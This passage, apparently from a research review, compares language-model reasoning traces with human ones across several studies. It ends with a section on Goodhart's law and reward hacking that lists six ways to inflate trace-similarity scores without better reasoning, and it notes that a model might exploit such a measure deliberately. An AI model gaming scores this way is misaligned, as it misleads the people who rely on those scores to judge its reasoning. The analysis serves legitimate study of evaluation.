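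Nam and colleagues compared the experts' choices with 36 automatic methods. These included word overlap, 16 embedding models, topic models (which describe a text by the mix of topics in it) and language-model judges. A judge can name the odd one out directly, but an embedding model gives only a similarity for each pair of texts. For texts A, B and C, Nam and colleagues convert these similarities into a probability that C is the odd one out:

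$$P(C)=\frac{s_{AB}}{s_{AB}+s_{AC}+s_{BC}}$$

The more alike A and B are, the more likely C is to be the odd one out. Nam and colleagues then measure the Hellinger distance between the method's probabilities and the shares of experts who chose each text. The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Method | Mathematics comments | Essay comments |
|---|---|---|
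| Equal probability for all three texts | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The embeddings look no better than guessing on the mathematics comments, but the conversion from cosines to probabilities puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose the cosines are 0.80 for A and B, 0.75 for A and C, and 0.70 for B and C, and all the experts choose C. C is also the least similar to the other two by cosine, but the formula gives it a probability of only 0.80/2.25, or 0.36, so the distance is 0.64. A judge that named C every time would get a distance of 0. Embeddings could therefore pick the right text quite often and still score close to 0.65.

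A small test of style provides evidence against embeddings without depending on this conversion. Nam and colleagues took two mathematics comments with low similarity scores and rewrote them more formally without changing their content. Their embedding similarity rose by between 17% and 82%, depending on the encoder, while the scores of two language-model judges changed by 5% or less. If this holds more widely, a model's polished trace would get a lower similarity score when compared with a person's hurried notes, even where both make the same observations.

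The judges also had limits. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice on 70.6% of the mathematics triplets that the experts found easy, but on only 44.1% of the difficult ones, compared with 33% for guessing. On difficult essay triplets, it was further from the experts (a distance of 0.56) than the ada embeddings were (0.46), probably because the experts were split and the embeddings' nearly equal probabilities were closer to a split vote. Nam and colleagues recommend using judges to sort texts before human review, but advise against replacing the reviewers.

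These results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, whose content score did at least as well as a language-model judge. Two differences in method could explain this. Nam and colleagues gave each comment a single embedding, sometimes by averaging its sentences, so they tested something close to whole-trace similarity rather than matching the texts point by point. Their judge also had to choose one text as the most different, so it could not be lenient in the way GPT-5.6 was.

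### A weak model with the highest step precision

Step-by-step matching can also disagree badly with human judgement. For Social Genome, Mathur and colleagues asked trained annotators to rate 48 model traces without knowing which model wrote them. The annotators watched the video, read the question and knew the right answer. Their ratings included how fully a trace covered the relevant evidence, from 1 to 5, and whether its reasoning was valid (1) or not (0). They agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 for both ratings.

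The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples. "Close matches" is the average count of steps above the 0.6 threshold.

| Model | Correct answers | Step precision | Close matches | DifferenceSequence | Coverage rating | Validity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74% | 0.434 | 1.04 | 0.46 | 4.75 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.402 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 5.00 | 1 |
| LLaVA-Video | 63% | 0.446 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 4.00 | 1 |
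| LongVA | 58% | 0.390 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 4.50 | 1 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 36% | 0.452 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| VideoChat2 | 26% | 0.386 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 1.25 | 0 |

Video-ChatGPT had the highest step precision even though it answered about half as many questions correctly as the two best models and its traces received the lowest ratings. Its lead over LLaVA-Video is tiny here, but with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt, it led the next-best model by 0.044 to 0.051, while its accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. GPT-4o had the lowest step precision of the six models in those same three settings. Annotators rated its traces in two of them, with one and four examples, and gave them the highest marks for coverage.

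Mathur and colleagues regard the ratings as support for the trends in their automatic scores. The table supports this for DifferenceSequence, which separates the four models with valid traces from the other two, but not for step precision. The ratings also cover only about eight traces per model, and the annotators judged quality rather than likeness to the human trace.

The published figures suggest some explanations, although Mathur and colleagues did not test them. One is that many of Video-ChatGPT's traces had only one step, and so had no further weak steps to lower their average. Human traces average 3.89 steps, so if all of a model's traces had one step, the average difference in length would be 2.89. Video-ChatGPT's was 2.90 with either one or two worked examples. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the difference was 3.43 with no examples and 3.46 with four. In those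 settings, some traces must have been much longer, or empty.

Vague steps may also have helped. Suppose another model watched the video in the running example and wrote only "The woman is reacting to something", with invented similarities of 0.58, 0.35 and 0.50 to the three human steps. Its step precision would be 0.58, nearly as high as the original three-step trace's 0.60. If the original trace had another irrelevant step with a best match of 0.30, its precision would drop to 0.53 and the vague trace would rank first, even though the vague trace has no close matches and the original has two. Video-ChatGPT similarly combined high precision with few close matches. Mathur and colleagues' filter for repeated questions could also have missed a reworded one.

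GPT-4o's precision may be low simply because it said it could not help with several questions before answering them. If that statement stayed in the trace, it counted as a step with no counterpart in the human trace.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Even a score that perfectly matched readers' judgements of similarity would not show whether the reasoning was sound. Checking soundness usually takes an expert, but a program can do it for iGSM, a collection of artificial school mathematics problems, because each problem comes with a record of which quantities depend on which. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on these problems and had a program check each trace the models wrote. A trace counts as valid if every step uses the right quantities, all already defined, and gets the arithmetic right, and if the trace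 ends with the quantity to be found.

The main model learned only from valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. Puduppully and colleagues then tested it on longer problems:

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces contained no error that a reader could find without going back to the problem. Nearly all of them had a step that used the wrong quantity. In one of the paper's examples, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To find the number of organs per manatee, the solver has to add the glands to the other organs. Adding the number of manatees instead gives the same total, so the answer is right even though the step makes no sense.

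A similarity score would barely reflect this mistake. The valid and invalid versions of the step differ by one letter in the notation of these traces, so an embedding comparison would probably give them nearly the same score. Their sequences of labels, such as "calculation", would be identical.

Puduppully and colleagues also found that a trace can help a model even if it is unreadable. They trained another model on traces in which a scrambled block of words and numbers replaced the first 30% of the sentences. The model learned to write such blocks, and none of its traces was valid. It still answered 74.9% of problems with 15 operations correctly, compared with 24.7% for a model that wrote no trace. The traces evidently helped the model, though they would score badly against any human solution.

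The models have only 124 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems, so the percentages may not apply to those systems. The study also didn't measure faithfulness, so a model that wrote an invalid trace could still have done sound computation internally.

Sun and colleagues studied much larger models, comparing 11,176 pairs of traces that shared a correct answer with 225 pairs that shared a wrong one. The content score tended to be lower when the answer was wrong. A reviewer who read only the least similar quarter of the pairs would find 44.0% of the shared errors, compared with 25% in a random quarter. But most of this advantage comes from difficulty, because traces differ more and errors are more common on hard questions. Among questions of equal difficulty, the difference in score between right and wrong answers was small and could have been due to chance.

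Very similar traces can also share a mistake. One question was whether Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency. The answer key says yes, but Claude Opus 4.6 answered no in all seven languages, each time because it took "European political agency" to mean an institution of the European Union or a similar body. These traces had an average content score of 0.756, well above the 0.598 for correct answers in the same set of questions.

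### Steps that look important and steps that matter

Faithfulness requires yet another kind of test, because it concerns the effect of a step on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this effect by interrupting a model's trace at each step and having the model finish it 50 times. They call the resulting quantity the step's advantage:

$$A=P(\text{original answer}\mid\text{trace including the step})-P(\text{original answer}\mid\text{trace before the step})$$

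In the running example, suppose the model would conclude that something surprised the woman in 90% of its attempts both before and after writing m1. The advantage of m1 would then be zero, even though its cosine similarity to h1 is 0.80.

Steps with similar wording can have very different advantages. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake. The first time, it doubted its setup of the problem in general, and the probability of its eventual answer did not change. The second time, it doubted the coordinates of a particular point. It then found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. A human trace with a similar doubt could easily match both steps.

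Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could read a trace and find its important steps, defined as those that changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test met this definition. The best untrained judge scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models that the team trained for the task did much better on traces with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important. On traces with correct answers, the figure was only 8% to 16%, although about 72% was achievable. The text of a correct solution therefore seems to contain little information about which steps were important, at least for the small models in this study.

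In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave a model 100 descriptions of everyday moral conflicts, with and without a hint about whether the writer was in the wrong. The hint raised agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%, and reduced the share of traces with at least one important step from 58% to 15%. The model still wrote out reasons after seeing the hint, and those reasons could closely resemble a person's while having little effect on the verdict.

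Advantage can also understate a step's importance. If a model would almost certainly make a calculation anyway, that calculation has an advantage close to zero, even though the solution depends on it. A low value therefore means that the step did little to change the model's likely result, but it doesn't prove that the step was unnecessary.

### Several valid traces

A low similarity score doesn't prove that the reasoning is bad either, because a question can have several good explanations. Sun and colleagues describe a model that explained, in English and in Spanish, why it isn't safe to wear sandals in snow. The English trace discusses exposed feet, freezing temperatures and whether thick socks would help. The Spanish one lists the risks and compares sandals with winter boots. Both are sensible and reach the same conclusion, yet their content score is 0.338 and their order score is 0.009,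 so either trace would look like a failure if the other were the reference.

The iGSM checker avoids this problem because it compares a trace with the dependencies in the problem rather than with one written solution. Two calculations that don't depend on each other can therefore come in either order. Social questions have no comparable set of dependencies to check against, and people don't always agree on the answers, let alone the reasons. When Mathur and colleagues had two people answer each Social Genome question without seeing the answer key, Cohen's kappa for their choices was 0.60.

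When no program can check the steps, the agreement between several people's traces can serve as a baseline for the model's score. Suppose a second person watches the video in the running example and writes a sound explanation that mentions the woman's hands and a remark by her friend. If this explanation had an F1 of 0.55 against the first person's trace, the model's 0.59 would not suggest that the model reasons differently from people. If most people's explanations scored 0.80 against one another, the same 0.59 would mean that the model had left out something people usually include or added something they usually don't.

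## What comparisons with human traces have found

### Explanations of social scenes

People who answered Social Genome's questions without seeing the answer key were right 85.3% of the time. The two best models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, reached 74.4% and 71.0% with no worked examples in their prompts. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both with much stronger models, so the 11-point gap between people and the best model may not hold for current systems.

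The highest whole-trace similarity was 0.52, for Gemini without examples. The other models scored between 0.41 and 0.49 in the same setting. Mathur and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty matching the meaning of human traces. But because they had only one human trace per question, they could only compare these scores with 1, and two people would score 1 only if they wrote practically the same thing.

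Gemini with four examples had the best score on DifferenceSequence, which compares the kinds of evidence and their order, at 0.53. Differences in length limit this score, and Gemini's traces differed from the human ones by about four steps on average. For an eight-step trace and a four-step reference, length alone would account for about 0.33 of the 0.47 gap to a perfect score. Both the models and the annotators were asked for five to ten steps, and the models followed this request more closely.

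The counts of shared evidence are more informative. These are for prompts without examples:

| Kind of evidence | Steps in an average human trace | Shared with Gemini 1.5 Flash | Shared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Verbal | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Vocal | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Outside knowledge | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

GPT-4o nearly matched people in its use of visual evidence, but both GPT-4o and Gemini seem to have used much less outside knowledge than people did. The tags may exaggerate this gap. At least 39% of the human steps have both a channel tag and a tag for outside knowledge. The models' prompt presented outside knowledge as an alternative to the three channels, so a model may have tagged such a step only as visual. Gemini's count for outside knowledge rose to 1.7 when its prompt included four human examples, which fits this explanation.

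Mathur and colleagues also describe the model traces as flatter than the human ones. In the human trace they print, the writer combines small cues, such as a brief movement of the lips, into an intermediate conclusion and then reasons from that. The models do this less and treat more cues as separate evidence. The claim rests on a few printed examples. Annotators rated how well the models' steps built on one another, giving Gemini 4.25 out of 5 and GPT-4o 3.00, but they did not rate any human traces. The researchers also told people to start with low-level observations and build up to higher-level concepts, but asked the models only for reasoning steps in bullet points. Some of the hierarchy in the human traces may therefore come from the instructions.

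The length of human traces can also be compared with model accuracy, which needs no similarity score. Models did worst on the questions that people had explained most briefly. Gemini answered 70% of those correctly and 80% of the questions with the longest human traces, while LLaVA-Video answered 58% and 80% correctly. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people explain a question briefly when they infer the answer at once from implicit cues and knowledge of the context. In one-step human traces, 53% of the first steps used outside knowledge, compared with 33% in five-step traces. But a short trace may also mean that the annotator made less effort or that the question was unclear.

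Writing a trace did not make the two best models more accurate in this setting. When they gave only an answer, Gemini scored 75.6% and GPT-4o scored 72.1%, each about one point higher than with a trace. The models may have settled on their answers without using the steps they wrote. If so, the model and human traces would both be justifications, since the annotators also knew the answer before they wrote.

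### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning* avoids the problem of relying on a single reference by collecting many human traces for each question. Li and colleagues released a first version in November 2025, with 54 human think-aloud traces and about 170,000 model traces. They concluded that people organise ideas in hierarchies and monitor their own thinking, while models mostly reason forward one step at a time. The current version, with 1,346 human and 192,212 model traces, concludes instead that models show nearly every element of reasoning found in people but differ in how they monitor and control it.

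The elements come from research in psychology and cognitive science. There are 28 of them, in four groups:

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Invariants: properties of any valid reasoning | logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
| Metacognitive controls: choosing and supervising an approach | self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
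| Representations: ways of organising knowledge | sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organisation |
| Operations: what the solver does with that knowledge | context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

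Forward chaining means reasoning from known facts towards a goal, and backward chaining means starting from the goal and asking what it requires. Selective attention means picking out the relevant details. Verification means checking a particular step, while evaluation means judging how the reasoning is going overall. Self-awareness covers remarks about what the solver knows or can do.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the passages that show each element and scored each element for the whole trace as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). In the running example, it might mark h1 and h2, the observations about the woman, as selective attention and h3 as forward chaining.

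Most of the 192,212 model traces have no human counterpart. They include 18,000 traces for problems with images, which other researchers had assembled from existing collections or written from templates and refined with models. The direct comparison between people and models uses 30 new problems that require no specialist knowledge. Ten are story problems, which set a calculation in a short narrative. Ten ask the solver to diagnose a situation and propose a remedy, and ten are case analyses, in which several people's interests conflict and the goals are unclear. Li and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific, and each person solved one to 13 problems while thinking aloud. Fifteen models each solved all 30 problems once.

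### Where people and models differ

Every element that occurs in the human traces also occurs in the model traces, and 25 of the 28 elements are more frequent in the model traces. The exceptions are context awareness, self-awareness and spatial organisation, the last of which hardly occurs in either group.

Longer traces have room for more elements, and the median model trace has 475 words against 326 for people. Li and colleagues therefore adjust each score $s$ for the number of words $w$:

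$$s'=s\times\frac{\log 368}{\log w}$$

The figure 368 is the median length of all the traces. The adjustment is mild, raising the scores of a 326-word trace by 2% and lowering those of a 475-word trace by 4%.

The adjusted averages contradict part of the first version's conclusion. Hierarchical organisation scores 0.90 in models and 0.34 in people. Models also score higher than people on verification (0.67 against 0.41) and evaluation (0.94 against 0.61). Several things changed between the versions, including the problems people worked on, so the number of human traces may not be the only reason for the new result. The first version also reported backtracking in more than 80% of every model's traces, but models average only 0.30 out of 2 for backtracking on the 30 new problems.

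People and models also differ in how often they succeeded. GPT-4.1 judged 38% of the human answers correct, while the published averages imply a figure of about 80% for models. A comparison of all human traces with all model traces is therefore largely one of failed human attempts with successful model attempts. It is safer to separate the two outcomes:

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
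|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Context awareness | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Self-awareness is 7.5% more frequent in people overall, but slightly more frequent in models among correct traces. The overall difference comes from failed attempts, in which people say things like "I am not good at this type of problems" and models seldom do. Context awareness is more frequent in people whether or not the answer was correct.

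Failed human traces are also much less coherent than successful ones. People devoted 25% of their reasoning to metacognitive controls when they failed and 17% when they succeeded, mainly because they talked more about their own limits. Failed model traces are nearly as coherent as successful ones but contain far less checking. A reader could therefore often tell from the transcript that a person was struggling, but a model's failed trace would still read smoothly.

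Part of this contrast may come from the grading. For problems without a single right answer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answer, and GPT-4.1 marked a response correct if it was at least as good as the reference. A hesitant spoken answer could lose to a well-organised written one even if its advice was sound. If "incorrect" partly means "less polished", incorrect answers would be less coherent almost by definition.

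The main finding of the current version concerns what happens when problems become less clearly defined. These are the changes in the adjusted scores between story problems and case analyses:

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |

People kept track of their goals and checked their reasoning about as much on both kinds of problem, while models did much less of both when they could not recompute the answer. Li and colleagues think this fits how developers train reasoning models, by rewarding answers that a program can check, but they did not test this explanation. This evidence is stronger than the overall averages because it compares each group with itself. If speaking aloud made people leave out the same amount of checking on every problem, the omission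 would not affect the difference between the two kinds. Models also had a higher average for verification, so theirs could drop by more.

### Reasoning topologies and guidance

The elements also have an order, which Li and colleagues represent as a graph. Its nodes are elements, and its edges depend on where the marked passages stand in the text:

- "Parallel" means that two passages cover almost the same text.
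- "Contains" means that at least 80% of one passage lies inside the other.
- "Next" covers the remaining cases and links a passage to the one that follows it.

If GPT-4.1 marked h1 and h2 as selective attention and h3 as both forward chaining and abstraction, the graph would have "next" edges from selective attention and a "parallel" edge between the other two. The formula printed for "contains" requires the inner passage to end no earlier than the outer one, so a short passage in the middle of a long one would count as "next". If the software follows this formula, the graphs understate nesting.

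To summarise many graphs, the procedure builds a path of up to seven elements, called a reasoning topology. The typical topology starts with the element that most often comes first and repeatedly follows the most frequent edge to a new element. The successful topology instead follows the elements and edges most closely associated with correct answers. The measure of association is normalised pointwise mutual information:

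$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

The NPMI of $x$ and $y$ is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. Suppose that 40% of traces contain selective attention, 50% are correct, and 30% have both features. If the two features were unrelated, only 20% of traces would have both. The NPMI is log(0.30/0.20) divided by −log 0.30, or 0.34.

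On problems with a fixed procedure and on diagnosis problems, the typical topology of the model traces starts with forward chaining, while the successful one starts with selective attention. Models usually begin working towards an answer immediately, but successful traces more often begin by picking out what matters. On the 30 shared problems, the successful topologies of people and models have five of their seven elements in common. However, a topology is a composite in which each edge reflects a pair of elements, and perhaps no single trace contains the whole path.

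The typical topology for fixed-procedure problems ends with backtracking and self-awareness, both of which are weakly associated with failure. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanovic, 2026) reports a related pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which was not in the comparison on the 30 shared problems. The model keeps returning to formulations of a problem that it has already explored, which hinders it from exploring new ones. Hard problems probably produce both more going back and more failures, so neither result shows that going back causes failure.

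Li and colleagues then turned the successful topologies into instructions. For each type of problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the topology as a plan in ordinary language, and the researchers placed this plan before the problem. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each of 11 types, choosing problems so that each model had originally solved half of them. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with five models in each group:

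| Models, by accuracy without guidance | All problem types | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Lowest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

The gain of 9.7 points applies to the five strongest models on dilemmas (+18.8), case analyses (+8.4) and design problems (+2.0). Averaged over all models and problem types, the gain was 0.9 points. The first version had claimed improvements of "up to 60%", which was the best case.

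This experiment offers little evidence that models benefit from reasoning more like people. The topologies behind the instructions came from the large collection of model traces, so the models were following a summary of successful model reasoning. Li and colleagues also compared guided answers only with unguided ones. The instructions for dilemmas were 1,215 words long, and another long prompt asking for a careful answer might have produced some of the same gain, particularly since a language model judged the answers.

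### Models in the role of a student

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* tested how GPT-4.1 continues a learner's spoken reasoning. Ten students made 630 remarks while solving problems about quantities in chemical reactions with tutoring software. For each one, the model had to play a novice and supply the next remark. In the simple condition, it received only the student's previous remark. In the extended condition, it also received the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

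The average cosine similarity between the model's remark and the student's was 0.16 in the simple condition and 0.19 in the extended one. Social Genome's step precision, computed with the same encoder, is much higher at around 0.4, but it uses the closest of several human steps, whereas each remark here had only one possible match. A person's next remark is also hard to predict, so another student might have done no better than GPT-4.1. The study did not test this by comparing students with one another.

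The model's remarks scored higher on coherence, meaning similarity to the preceding context, than the students' own remarks did, by 0.22 in the simple condition and 0.44 in the extended one. They were also much longer. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the whole problem and solved it in several steps. When another said "Let's get the second hint", the model explained the entire solution. More information about the student's situation made the model less like a student in coherence, although it slightly raised the similarity score.

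Some of the excess coherence may come from length and repetition. A student can see the problem on the screen and has no reason to restate it, but a model that restates it makes its trace more similar to the context. The prompt also contained little about how novices talk. The experiment therefore shows how GPT-4.1 behaves by default, and a prompt with examples of real student remarks might produce traces closer to those of students. The smaller open model WizardLM-2 showed the same excess coherence.

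GPT-4.1 also predicted whether the student would get the next step right. The students succeeded on about 36% of steps, while the model's average estimate was 69% in the simple condition and 83% in the extended one. The overestimate was much smaller when the model had to answer yes or no, with success predicted for 42% of steps in the simple condition and 56% in the extended one. With both forms of the question, its predictions barely distinguished the steps students got right from those they got wrong. Extra context increased GPT-4.1's overestimate but reduced WizardLM-2's in the yes-or-no version, from 52 to 38 percentage points.

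### Speech, written explanation and generated text

The findings conflict on whether human or model traces are more hierarchical. In Social Genome, the human traces build small observations into larger conclusions, and the model traces look flat. On Li and colleagues' 30 problems, models score more than twice as high as people for hierarchical organisation. The term does not mean quite the same thing in both studies, and the tasks differ. The human texts also differ. Social Genome's annotators knew the answer and could arrange their reasons in a spreadsheet, while Li and colleagues' participants were thinking aloud and had to speak before they knew where their reasoning would lead.

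The running example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose the person who wrote h1 to h3 had instead talked while watching the video: "Oh, she's backing off. What did he tell her? Yeah, she wasn't expecting that." The interpretation is the same, but the viewer doesn't mention the woman's voice or how people usually react. If the best matches for the model's three steps were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.35, its step precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.42, although the model's trace had not changed.

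When speaking, people also leave out steps they have practised so often that they no longer notice them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why most elements appear more often in model traces. It cannot easily explain why people show more context awareness, but the wording of the problems might. One problem begins by telling the solver that "you" feel disconnected from a friend who is slow to answer messages. In Li and colleagues' example, the human participant talked about how much quick replies mattered to them, while the model Olmo-3-7B analysed a situation that "the user" had described.

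Unspoken steps could also affect the comparison between problem types. People may silently check a familiar sum in a story problem, but a case analysis has fewer routine checks to leave out. The transcripts would then understate human verification on story problems, and the true drop from story problems to case analyses would be larger than 0.16 and closer to the models' 0.76. The results for goal management and self-awareness seem less vulnerable to this problem, because people's scores rose while the models' fell.

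A direct test would have the same people think aloud on some problems and write explanations for others, with the answer visible in half the cases. Comparing each person's spoken and written traces would show how much the scores change when only the collection method changes. Wurgaft and colleagues compared people who thought aloud with people who worked silently, but that comparison can't measure this effect because the silent group left only answers.

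## How a single similarity score can be gamed

A similarity score is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as how well a model understands a scene. When people use the score only to describe traces, it just needs to roughly track the quality of the reasoning. It has to meet a higher standard when they use it to choose between prompts, models or, in training, a model's many attempts at a task. Choosing the highest scores favours good reasoning, but it equally favours anything else that raises the score. The harder people search for high scores, the more likely they are to find traces that score well but contain bad reasoning.

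### Goodhart's law

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, each of which can affect reasoning traces.

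Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. In the simplest model, the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus random noise:

$$M=G+\text{noise}$$

A trace with a very high score is probably good, but probably also lucky. Suppose a model explains the woman's reaction 100 times and we keep the trace with the highest step precision. That trace may have won because it says "steps back", as the human annotator happened to, where equally good traces say "retreats". If quality and luck vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, a trace that scores 0.20 above average is expected to be only 0.10 better than average. Selecting the top trace still helps, but less than its score suggests. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest form to deal with, because we can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to discount a high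 score.

The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law* analyses the same model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. But when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and among the top scores a higher measure goes with a *lower* value of the goal. A cosine cannot exceed 1, which limits the error in any score that averages cosines. The count of close matches has no upper limit, so a trace that repeated one good step a thousand times would rank first.

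Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it. Among traces of three to eight steps, more close matches may well mean that the model noticed more of what the person noticed. But 40 close matches with a four-step human trace can't mean the model noticed more, because the human trace has only four steps to match.

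In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure directly, but the goal doesn't improve because the two were connected only through something else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but selecting for length would then produce answers that are longer and no better. The same can happen with reasoning traces. A viewer who listens carefully to the video will probably both mention the woman's voice and understand the scene. Instructing a model to include at least one vocal step would increase the overlap in vocal steps between its trace and the human one, but it would not make the model use the audio. As described earlier, LongVA's output mentioned a woman's tone even though the model receives no sound.

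Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer seeking a high place in a public ranking of traces could find out which encoder the ranking uses, then train a model to write sentences that this encoder places close to typical human steps. A model might also exploit the measure deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its 2022 experiments because the models were not capable enough, but warns that later systems might do it.

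### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of a proxy that can mislead. It concerns policies, which are ways of behaving, such as a model's tendency to write certain kinds of trace. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

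$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from policy $\pi'$ to policy $\pi$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean three rooms. Here, the rooms correspond to the three points in the human trace, which are the woman's movement, her voice and the interpretation. Suppose each point is worth 1, so the true reward is the number of points a trace covers.

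- A proxy that counts the movement and the voice but ignores the interpretation is unhackable, provided that a policy either always covers a point or never does. Any difference in the proxy is at least 1, and the ignored point is worth only 1, so it can cancel the difference but not reverse it.
- A proxy that counts only the movement is hackable. It gives 1 to a trace that mentions nothing but the movement and 0 to a trace that covers the voice and the interpretation, although the latter is worth 2.

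The safe case disappears when a model chooses its words partly at random, as language models normally do. Suppose model A covers the movement half the time and never covers anything else, while model B covers the movement 40% of the time and always gives the interpretation. The proxy that ignores the interpretation averages 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, but the true reward averages 0.5 for A and 1.4 for B.

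Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a model can adopt any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically. The result also holds if the model is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, and a language model with a maximum length meets this condition if the situation is the text it has written so far. No similarity score is likely to rank every possible policy exactly as the quality of reasoning does, so we should expect all of them to be hackable.

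Training may never find the flaw, because the definition counts a pair of policies even if no training run would ever reach them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing reward that would fail to recognise solving climate change. This hardly matters, they say, because an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that only experiments can show how often hacking occurs.

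Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran such experiments in small artificial environments, such as a grid that an agent crosses square by square. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended them to create proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and gradually increased the pressure to maximise the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. That percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so we can't use it to estimate how often training on trace similarity would fail. The more informative finding is that the true reward can rise with the proxy at first and fall later, so good early results don't guarantee that later results will be good.

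### Six exploits in the running example

Each change in the table below raises one score for the model's trace about the surprised woman. The recall and whole-trace similarity figures depend on further invented similarities, explained below the table.

| Change to the model's trace | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only m1, the movement | step precision | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Write m1 ten times and nothing else | close matches (above 0.6) | 2 | 10 |
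| Add five guesses about the voice | step recall | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Add seven copies of m1 | F1 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Write empty steps with the right labels | DifferenceSequence | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Restate the question | whole-trace similarity | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Shortening a trace can raise its step precision. Deleting the irrelevant step about the kitchen raises it from 0.60 to 0.75, which is fair because the trace is better without that step. Deleting the interpretation as well raises precision to 0.80, even though the trace now consists of "The woman moves backward" and no longer explains anything. This second deletion lowers step recall from 0.58 to 0.43, but someone who looked only at precision would think the trace had improved both times.

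The count of close matches improves when the model repeats itself, because every copy of m1 passes the threshold by matching h1 again.

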